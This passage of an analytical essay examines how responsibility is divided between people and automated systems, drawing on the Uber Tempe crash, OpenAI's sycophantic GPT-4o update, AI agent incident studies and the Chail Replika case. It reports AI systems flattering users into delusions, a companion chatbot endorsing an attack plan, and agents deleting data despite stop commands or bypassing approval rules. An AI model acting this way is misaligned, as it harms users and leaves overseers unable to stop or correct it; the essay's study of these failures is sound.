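On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. An investigator looking for a careless operator could have ended the inquiry with that finding.

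The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, went further. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), does not follow CAST but contains most of what the method calls for, beginning with the order of events.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
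|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
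| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software reported no faults during the trip. Whenever it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and by then braking could not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

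In the last seconds before the crash, Vasquez had more power than anyone else to prevent it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Researchers call this automation complacency. It tends to get worse as the machine gets better, because there are fewer failures to keep the operator alert. The software gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact. It was designed to depend on her stepping in, but it had no way to detect whether she was watching.

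A camera in the car filmed her, but her supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. There were probably more, since the company checked infrequently and usually after a report. So many offenders should have suggested that the job itself was the problem, but Uber dealt with each person separately. Reason (1997) warns that responses such as "blame and train" relieve anxiety, because people can be seen to be doing something, but may not protect a system against future accidents.

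The company's managers and engineers had also removed several other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber set it to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

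Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had also carried a second person, who noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Rasmussen described this kind of drift. Each change had a sensible reason, but each made the remaining safeguards more important, until safety depended heavily on one person staying alert. Ahmed and colleagues similarly warn that a measure aimed at one risk in human-AI collaboration can make another worse.

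People at Uber already had some of the missing knowledge. Trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators routinely encountered real ones. But after Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, the software still could not anticipate jaywalkers. Arizona did not require developers to submit a safety plan before testing, and the federal road safety agency only invited them to submit safety self-assessments, so neither had the information it would have needed to intervene.

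After the crash, Uber made improvements that did not depend on finding a more conscientious driver than Vasquez. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software, and in Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

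Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching or if the car had braked in time, so both contributions were necessary. But the crash was not quite a joint failure, because the influence between driver and car ran almost entirely one way. The car's reliability encouraged Vasquez to look away, and her looking away did not change how the car drove. A feedback loop between the car and Uber is more plausible. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the second person partly because testing was going so well. Without a colleague who could report a driver for using a phone, Uber was less likely to learn that its drivers weren't watching.

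### The nearest human

Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that an Arizona prosecutor decided early in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The company had quickly reached a settlement with her family. But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

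In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern, in which responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that in Elish's analogy the human operator absorbs the moral and legal impact and protects the technological system.

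Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had no say over the braking delay, the missing second operator or the disabled Volvo system. But she controlled her phone, knew the rules forbade using it, and could probably have prevented the crash by looking up sooner. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an automated car endangers somebody. That is a fair question about a driver who has been watching the road and gets one second's notice, but it helps Vasquez less, because she would have had longer if she had been watching. If there was an injustice, it was that the criminal law punished only her, though many people had contributed.

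The idea arguably applies better to chatbot users. Someone who says that the surveyor should have known better is holding him responsible for controlling a system whose training and hidden instructions he could not see. Unlike Vasquez, he was also the person the system harmed, so he is being blamed for his own injury.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's own account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, written a few days after it withdrew the model, allows a similar analysis. The April 2025 update combined many separately tested changes, including changes to how the model used people's feedback, their stored memories and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the update was complex in Perrow's sense because testing the changes one at a time could not reveal what they would do in combination.

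Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, with some questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff did "vibe checks", chatting with the model to get a feel for it. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version.

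The automated results looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

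The trial with users was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. Asking a new group of users whether they like the model will not expose flattery that earlier users rewarded. The safety tests were unlikely to catch it either, because the surveyor had no malicious purpose and asked about prime numbers, not his health. Only the expert testers used a different standard, and they had doubts but no authority to stop the release.

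The control structure behind the chatbot has two loops. The fast one is the conversation, where each turn takes seconds. In the slow one, users rate replies, OpenAI uses the ratings in training, and staff test the new model and decide whether to release it. Once it is released, users rate its replies and the loop repeats. Each round can take months, but it affects every user. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

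The surveyor belongs to both loops. If he gives a thumbs-up to the message that calls his idea original, he may help make the chatbot slightly more flattering to other users. The rested number theorist, who notices that the chatbot is misleading and closes the window in irritation, may leave no rating. OpenAI would then learn only from the person it was misleading.

This table shows each controller's position at the time of the update. The entries for users, families and doctors also draw on the cases described earlier.

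| Controller | What it knew | What it could change | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the chatbot wrote, and whether it was pleasant to read | His messages, his ratings, and whether to continue | An independent check on his belief, and a clear notice that the model had changed |
| Staff who trained the model | That sycophancy was a risk, which colleagues had discussed for some time | The feedback signals and their weights | A test for sycophancy before release, and news of what users did after rating a reply |
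| Expert testers | That something felt wrong | What they reported to colleagues | Measurements that could confirm or refute their impression |
| Those who approved the release | The good scores, the users' approval and the testers' doubts | Whether to release, delay or withdraw the model | Evidence about long conversations and vulnerable users |
| Family and doctors | That the person was unwell | His treatment, and sometimes his access to the chatbot | The transcript, unless he showed it to them |

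The user is an unusual controller because the system's replies can alter the judgement needed to evaluate them. Vasquez could have judged the road well if she had looked at it. The surveyor did read every reply, but the replies were altering his judgement. Shah and Morrin's patient asked ChatGPT about mania and received a reassuring answer. When a system affects the judgement of the person who is supposed to supervise it, a warning to pay attention is a weak safeguard, and somebody outside the conversation has to be able to step in.

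OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its metrics were good, and announce smaller updates. The first two changes would supply a missing measurement and give testers' doubts more weight. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. That may help less, because a volunteer caught in a delusional spiral would probably review the model favourably.

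The faulty update was available for less than a week, so it cannot by itself explain a spiral that lasted a month. Withdrawing it just returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and versions of GPT-4o wrote most of the replies that Moore and colleagues later collected from delusional conversations. The episode is useful mainly because OpenAI described its decisions in unusual detail. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

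Users soon put pressure on the company in the other direction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many people protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some of them preferred its style or had built their work around it, so the protest doesn't show that they were unwell. Customers who missed GPT-4o could tell OpenAI within hours, whereas the psychiatric case reports took months to appear. Rasmussen's drift usually begins with a company trying to save money, but here customers' affection for a product pushed in the same direction.

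OpenAI might have found the problem in advance by using STPA, Leveson's method for analysing hazards before an accident. An analyst using STPA identifies the circumstances in which each instruction in a control structure would be unsafe. For example, "Reward the replies that users approve" is unsafe when the user is mistaken or ill. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers without a structured method try STPA on a narrow problem first, and publish whichever method they use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to the danger that people lose control of AI systems. It notes that STPA has found hazards in other industries that less structured methods missed, but that no method can guarantee to find them all. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) combines STPA with hazard analysis by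 a language model.

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, however. They had no step that turned that risk into a test the model had to pass. STPA might have helped, because it turns each unsafe instruction into a requirement that somebody has to meet, but only if managers had been willing to delay a popular update.

### What a user can see, stop and undo

An AI agent changes the control structure because it can act between the user's messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Canwen Wang and three colleagues, examines 695 incidents from two public databases and sorts them into 12 failure modes. Some occur while the agent is working, for example when the user cannot see what it is doing. Others arise after an error, such as when the user has no time to stop an action or no way to reverse it. The rest develop over repeated use, such as when a person comes to depend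 on the system. One incident can involve several modes.

Wang and colleagues also divided the incidents by how autonomous the AI was. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the person took part in each step, as in an ordinary chat. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent took the lead and the person mostly delegated, approved or watched. All 12 modes occurred in both groups but took different forms. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 were high-autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. By contrast, 49 of the 54 incidents involving unhealthy dependency were low-autonomy, because someone can become dependent on a chatbot just by talking to it.

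The researchers conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company deploys an agent, not only on the underlying model. In their example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report prices, he would have received a list. In another case, a woman repeatedly told an agent from her phone to stop deleting her email, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

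An approval step doesn't always solve the problem. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed the rule. It then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Even where the step is enforced, people may start to approve everything, much as Vasquez stopped watching the road. Wang and colleagues' collection includes the case of a Tesla driver who died in a crash after months of regular Autopilot use. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last journey, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

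The conclusion about deployment is plausible, but the incidents cannot prove it. They involve different products, tasks and years, so the study never compares one model under two arrangements. The researchers classed an incident as high autonomy if the person had little involvement in each step, so people in that group had fewer chances to intervene partly by definition. They propose a better test that would change only the arrangement and keep the model and task the same. They also warn that their counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report, so the counts cannot show how common each failure is.

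The surveyor could see every reply and stop whenever he liked, so by these standards he had plenty of control. He could not undo his resignation, but no setting in the chatbot would have changed that. The taxonomy has one category for a system whose behaviour drifts and another for a person who becomes dependent, and his case could go into both. It has no category for a person and a system that each make the other worse, so a coder could record both problems without recording that they were connected.

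### Does this let the powerful off?

Investigators who avoid blame may seem to protect those with the most power. If everyone from the driver to the state of Arizona contributed to Herzberg's death, a company can present its decisions as one cause among many. It can also say that the system failed without acknowledging that people designed the system.

The usual reply is that finding causes and assigning fault are separate tasks. Under its regulations, the US National Transportation Safety Board does not investigate to determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. The rationale for such rules is that witnesses speak more freely when their words are less likely to be used against them. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue questions of fault separately.

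The reply largely holds in the Tempe case. The prosecutor cleared Uber months before the NTSB published its report, so the blame-free investigation was not why the company avoided charges. The report was very damaging to Uber. It described the company's safety culture as inadequate and listed the safeguards Uber had removed. These findings would not have become public if the investigators had looked only at Vasquez's phone use.

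But the tasks are not as separate in practice as they are in law. The NTSB had to name a "probable cause", and chose Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's own evidence suggests that working emergency brakes would probably have saved Herzberg too, so this ranking needs a justification, which the list of causes does not provide. Many readers will take the probable cause as a finding of guilt, despite the regulations. CAST avoids this problem because investigators using it do not have to pick a main cause.

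A good causal analysis also gives people who assign blame much of the information they need. It is hard to judge a manager fairly without knowing what he knew, what he could have changed and which warnings reached him. Those facts make it harder for him to shift the blame to the driver, though they do not settle what he owed to other people.

The objection has more force against OpenAI's account, even though that account is candid. The NTSB is independent of Uber and obtained the car's data, the video recordings and the company's records. OpenAI investigated itself and chose what to publish. Its account uses "we" throughout, so a reader cannot tell who decided to go ahead despite the testers' doubts. It also does not discuss whether competition affected the timing of the release or describe anyone the update harmed, and an outside investigator would have asked about all three.

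## If thinking is shared with a chatbot, whose delusion is it?

Accident investigators look beyond the last person to make a mistake and study the whole organisation. Some researchers take a similarly wide view of thinking, known as distributed cognition, and hold that processes such as remembering and reasoning can span people and the tools they use. If they are right, the surveyor's false belief may have formed across him and the chatbot, and we can ask how much of it was his.

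Edwin Hutchins began to develop the idea that thinking can be shared in the 1980s, when he studied the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the sailors and their instruments as one system that computes the ship's position. He argues that a group can have cognitive abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members. It can also have weaknesses of its own. When he simulated groups of communicating networks on a computer, more communication did not always improve their performance.

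In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes a smaller example, an MD-80 airliner coming in to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend the flaps and slats to change the wing's shape so that it keeps producing enough lift. The right speed for each change depends on the plane's weight. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a gauge and opens a booklet at the matching card. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with flaps and slats retracted, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the main speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. After that they don't need to recall the numbers, because they can see the needle approaching a marker. Hutchins concludes that the bugs are part of how the cockpit as a whole remembers, and that they do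 not improve either pilot's memory.

The cockpit is also good at catching mistakes. Each pilot compares his dial with the other pilot's and with the card, whose printed numbers the crew cannot change. The surveyor and his chatbot had nothing like that card. The chatbot's replies changed with his assumptions, so he could not find an error by comparing his assumptions with the replies.

### Otto's notebook

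In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) apply a similar idea to a single person's beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. In their view, the entry guides his actions the way the memory guides hers, and it shouldn't matter that the entry is outside his skull.

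The argument applies equally to mistakes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by accident. On their view, he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and this false belief is partly in his notebook.

Most tools are less closely tied to their users than Otto's notebook, so some philosophers treat distributed cognition as a matter of degree. Lucy Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) quotes the philosopher Richard Heersmink's list of eight dimensions along which a person and a tool can be more or less integrated. Here is a rough score for the notebook and the surveyor's chatbot.

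| Dimension | Otto's notebook | The surveyor's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Medium: he writes, and later reads | High: every message gets a reply that responds to it |
| Accessibility | High: he always carries it | High: it is on his phone at three in the morning |
| Durability of the connection | High: he uses it constantly, for everything | Medium: a month of heavy use, and the company can change the model |
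| Trust | High: he acts on it without checking | High: he resigns partly on the strength of it |
| Transparency (using the tool without noticing it) | High: he consults it almost automatically | Medium: he is aware of having a conversation |
| Ease of interpretation | High: the words are his own | High: it writes plain, fluent prose |
| Personalisation | High: he made every entry | High: it adapts to what he tells it |
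| Transformation of thinking | Medium: it replaces a failing memory | High: it supplies new arguments and plans |

The chatbot scores at least as high as the notebook on six of the eight dimensions. But the list has no weights and no threshold, so we can't use the total to decide whether the chatbot was part of the surveyor's thinking. The list also measures how much a person trusts a tool, whether or not the tool deserves that trust. A flattering chatbot may score higher than an honest one simply because people trust it more.

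The list also leaves out who writes the entries. Otto wrote everything in his notebook, and it stays as he left it, whereas the chatbot adds its own entries based on the surveyor's. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* draws a similar contrast between a static notebook and a chatbot, which has endless patience and can immediately arrange a user's experiences into a flattering story.

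### Hallucinating with a chatbot

People usually say that a chatbot hallucinates when it makes something up. Osler argues that a person can also hallucinate with a chatbot. She uses "hallucination" and "delusion" loosely, to cover ordinary false memories and self-serving stories as well as psychiatric symptoms. Many of her examples would not count as AI-associated delusions.

Sometimes the AI system introduces the error. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot that stores their past conversations. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, it lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and he searches Manhattan for it. Osler argues that if this Otto remembers by asking the chatbot, his remembering has itself gone wrong, which is worse than receiving one piece of bad information. An AI-generated photograph of him at the museum might give him something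 like a memory of having been there.

In other cases the user introduces the error and the chatbot builds on it. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The chatbot treats the story as true and suggests talking to her mother or instructing a lawyer. Its only information about her family is what she types, so better fact-checking would not help much.

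Osler thinks this second kind of error is especially seductive because a chatbot seems to be a companion as well as a tool. People use one another to check what is real. When she hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner about it, in case it is only her tinnitus. A notebook can't offer this confirmation, but a chatbot seems to, even to users who know it isn't a person. People can also mislead each other this way, as when a couple who both misremember an event grow more confident as they talk about it. But a friend would be more likely than a chatbot to look worried or ask an awkward question.

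These two roles are hard to reconcile. If the chatbot is part of the surveyor's own thinking, its agreement gives him no more independent support than rereading his notes would. It can offer a real second opinion only if it is outside his thinking. Osler could reply that the feeling of having a second opinion is enough to strengthen a belief, and that is probably right as a claim about psychology.

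### Jaswant Singh Chail

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, the man Torous cites as an example of co-authorship. On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer met Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the Replika app. When he asked Sarai whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. It reassured him that he could act earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be together in death.

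Chail believed he was a Sith, one of the villains of *Star Wars*, with a mission to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. Osler argues that this belief and his confidence in the plan were distributed across him and the chatbot, Sarai. She quotes replies in which Sarai called the plan "very wise" and Chail "very well trained", though neither phrase appears in the judge's published remarks.

The dates in those remarks count against her reading. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, to avenge the massacre and give his life a purpose. He applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, looked for a gun on the dark web, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December. Osler speculates that Sarai may have helped turn his delusions into action, since people with delusions often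 don't act on them, but he had already been preparing for months when he joined.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, thought he was a lonely, frustrated young man who was not psychotic, although the chatbot's support may have strengthened his intentions. Dr Brown diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and thought that Chail's depressed and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Hafferty thought that psychosis and depression had critically impaired his judgement and self-control.

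Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, though not before September, and that his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. But because Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he was ill, the judge held that his responsibility was "still significant". He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, under a hybrid order that would keep him in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough for prison. Lee (2023), in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, describes Chail as the first person in the UK to be jailed for treason in more than four decades. For each of the three offences, the judge took about a sixth off the sentence for mental disorder, but he made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

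Chail's belief that he and Sarai would be reunited after death, which he told Dr Brown was a large part of his motivation, is the best candidate for a delusion he shared with the chatbot. Even this belief had earlier origins, because he had heard a female voice since childhood and came to think that the voice and the app were the same person. He also went on experiencing Sarai in secure hospitals, presumably without access to Replika, until after he began antipsychotic medication in March 2022. His delusion therefore did not depend on continued use of the app in the way that Otto depends on his notebook for the address. A person and a chatbot may share the process that forms a delusion, even if the finished delusion belongs to the person alone.

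The chatbot also seems to have helped end the attack. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided he was not a killer, and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that account. Anyone who counts Sarai's encouragement as part of Chail's thinking has to count this reply too.

### Cause or part?

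Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, argue that a thing can be connected to someone's thinking, and even be indispensable to it, without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they ask why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to a mathematician. Shapiro, in a review of their work, illustrates the distinction by noting that he may be unable to dig a hole without a shovel, but his muscles don't extend into it. Adams and Aizawa accept in *The bounds of cognition* (2001) that thinking could extend beyond the body, but they say nobody has shown an actual case.

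Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that his view doesn't require pencils to think. No single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, so the question is whether the whole system does. Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto also depends on his notebook doing the job of a memory, not just on his being connected to it.

The objection is stronger against Osler's use of the Chail case. She points out that Sarai was accessible, responsive and personalised, and that Chail seems to have relied on its replies. These points show that the chatbot could have influenced him strongly, but they would be equally true if it were an outside cause, like a bad friend. Osler partly concedes this when she writes that even readers who reject distributed cognition should accept that exchanges with a chatbot can change a person's grasp of reality over time.

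In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they propose a stricter test, under which thinking spreads across a system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means. The surveyor and his chatbot would probably fail this test. When the mathematician produced the disproof, only the surveyor had a claim to defend or withdraw. The chatbot could have generated a retraction as readily as another compliment, and neither would have committed it to anything. But under this test, we must already know who takes responsibility before we can say whether the thinking was shared, so the theory can't tell us who is responsible.

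### What would follow for responsibility?

Perhaps very little depends on which side of this dispute is right. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Robert Clowes, Paul Smart and Heersmink that the largest questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation stay the same whether a device is part of someone's thinking or a cause of it. This seems true of most of the surveyor's case. On either theory, the chatbot wrote the same replies, the surveyor knew the same things when he resigned, and the company had run the same tests. The theories might still lead us to describe the wrong differently, and each description has its own difficulties.

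If the chatbot was part of the surveyor's mind, its errors seem to be his, just as the wrong address was Twin Otto's. Telakivi and colleagues explain that a person who uses a non-autonomous AI device in this way forms a single extended agent with it, rather than a partnership of two agents. A single agent has no partner to share responsibility with. This would be convenient for the company, because the more deeply its product was integrated into a customer's thinking, the more of the product's mistakes would belong to the customer.

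But a person can own a process without being at fault for it. If a brain tumour distorts a man's judgement, the judgement is still his, and we don't blame him for the tumour. Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street himself, whereas the surveyor wrote none of the chatbot's replies and had no say in its training.

A second possibility is that the chatbot reduced the surveyor's capacity to act responsibly. Telakivi and colleagues adopt three conditions for being a moral agent: a person must be able to choose freely, be able to deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and be motivated and able to act on the result. They imagine devices that help people meet these conditions. One imagined user, Riku, can't read other people's emotions and often upsets them without realising it. A helmet that detects emotions lets him notice and respond, so it becomes fair to hold him responsible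 in situations where it wasn't before.

Telakivi and colleagues also imagine devices that do the reverse. In their example, Jari buys a memory enhancer, which at first brings back real events in vivid detail. Later it begins to supply memories of events that never happened, and he bases his moral decisions on them. He can still reason, but from false premises, so they conclude that he is no longer capable of adequate moral deliberation. Jari resembles the surveyor, who falsely believed he had broken the world's encryption and reasonably inferred that he ought to warn somebody.

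Telakivi and colleagues notice that we readily count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but see Jari as an agent whose device is getting in his way. They defend this difference by arguing that whatever supports the abilities that make someone a moral agent belongs to the agent, and whatever suppresses those abilities is an outside influence. This protects Jari from blame, but it makes the boundary of a person depend on how well his equipment is working. The same chatbot could be part of a man's mind while it helps him with his accounts and an outside influence an hour later, when it endorses his theory of prime numbers. It would be simpler to say that the chatbot was a tool throughout, and that it first helped and then harmed his judgement.

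A person with reduced capacity can still be partly responsible. Telakivi and colleagues write that our judgement of the person should depend partly on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. They add that stopping can be hard, because such devices may be addictive and people can lose skills they no longer practise. Their devices are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a chatbot alone can remove a healthy adult's capacity for moral reasoning. In real cases such as Chail's, the person was often ill, and a court will tend to attribute the loss of capacity to the illness.

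The remaining possibility puts more responsibility on the company. Clowes imagines an Otto who keeps his list of favourite places in an app. The provider changes the service, and Otto's free subscription now gives him a generic top-ten list. He follows it without knowing the list is no longer his. If the app was part of his memory, the provider has altered his memory without asking, which sounds much worse than changing a product. OpenAI's April 2025 update similarly changed how ChatGPT replied to people who were already relying on it.

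If this gave users a right to keep their chatbot unaltered, it would protect harmful versions too. A user deep in a delusional spiral could complain that replacing a flattering model with a blunter one had damaged his mind, and some of those who protested the loss of GPT-4o said something close to that. Companies also have a commercial reason to listen to such complaints. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's view that less sycophancy would mean less engagement and lower profits. A duty to tell users about significant changes, and to let them retrieve what they have stored, would be easier to defend. That duty would make sense even if the chatbot were only a tool, but if it were part of the user's mind, there would be reason to treat a breach as more serious.

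### When nobody can separate the contributions

All these proposals assume that we can tell roughly what came from the person and what came from the AI system. The position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes how that distinction can break down, a problem it calls contribution dissolution. Someone may write every sentence of a document while an AI system shapes its central idea, or plan the document entirely on their own and let the system write nearly all of it. Readers can't tell from the finished text which happened. Ye argues that even a full record of the exchange can show where an idea came from but not who should answer for it.

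Ye's main example is the review of scientific papers. The machine-learning conference ICML banned AI use on one of its 2026 reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to catch violations, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye thinks this approach misses what matters, which is whether the reviewer has made the judgement his own. He can do that with a criticism from a model if he checks it and can defend it. If he submits a criticism he can't explain, the result is an unowned judgement, which has consequences but which nobody is prepared to defend.

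As a remedy, Ye proposes identifying the decisions for which a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, answer challenges and correct mistakes. This would let an institution assign responsibility without first working out who contributed what. Ye is writing about professional work rather than delusions, and supports the proposal with arguments and examples but does not test it.

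The surveyor would have passed much of this test. On the day he resigned, he would have sincerely endorsed his theory and explained it at length. He would have failed when challenged, because he responded to the disproof by saying the mathematician had taken a bribe. So a person's willingness to stand behind a belief is poor evidence that he has judged it properly, and his response to a counterexample is better evidence. The surveyor had no institution to arrange such a challenge at three in the morning, but his patent lawyer could have asked for a mathematician's opinion before taking his savings.

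## Can responsibility be divided into shares?

Suppose everyone agrees that both the surveyor and the chatbot contributed to his losses, and somebody then wants to divide responsibility between them, with 70 per cent for the surveyor and 30 per cent for the chatbot. People often divide bills and damages this way. Whether these figures mean anything depends on how the two causes combined, and on whether the person asking wants to know about causes, blame or money.

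### Causes that add and causes that interact

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006) first appeared in 1974, when scientists were arguing about how much of a person's intelligence comes from genes. Lewontin explains the difficulty with two pairs of builders. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. In the other pair, one man only prepares mortar for his partner to build with, and comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would tell us nothing about who did more.

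The two bricklayers' contributions add up because neither depends on the other. A man who lays 300 bricks a day adds 300 to the total whether or not his colleague turns up. The man with the mortar makes a difference only if there is a bricklayer, so his contribution can't be measured separately. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

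The surveyor would not have resigned without both his exhaustion and the chatbot's flattery. To measure how much each factor contributes, we have to look at many people instead of one.

### An invented example

Imagine four groups of 10,000 people each. Two groups are vulnerable, say because they are short of sleep and isolated, and two are not. In each pair, one group uses a sycophantic chatbot and the other uses a blunt one. The table gives the number of people in each group who suffer a serious loss, such as losing a job, because of a false belief. All the numbers are invented.

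| | Blunt chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 4 | 20 |

One person in 10,000 comes to harm even with neither cause present. Vulnerability alone adds 3 cases and the sycophantic chatbot alone adds 1, so if the causes simply added up, we would expect 5 cases where both are present. There are 20. The remaining 15 are the interaction effect:

20 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 15.

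So of the 19 extra cases, 3 belong to vulnerability, 1 to the chatbot, and 15 to the combination.

Curing everyone's vulnerability would cut the number harmed from 20 to 2, or by 90 per cent. Replacing the chatbot instead would cut it from 20 to 4, or by 80 per cent. These percentages add up to 170 because a harm that needs two causes can be prevented by removing either one, and so counts towards both. They are the right figures for deciding what to change, but they don't divide the harm, or responsibility for it, into shares.

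If neither cause protects anyone, at least 15 of the 20 people harmed were, like the surveyor, harmed only because both causes were present. We can't tell from the table who those people are or whether there was a feedback loop. We would see the same 15 cases if the chatbot sent everyone identical compliments and vulnerable people were more inclined to believe them.

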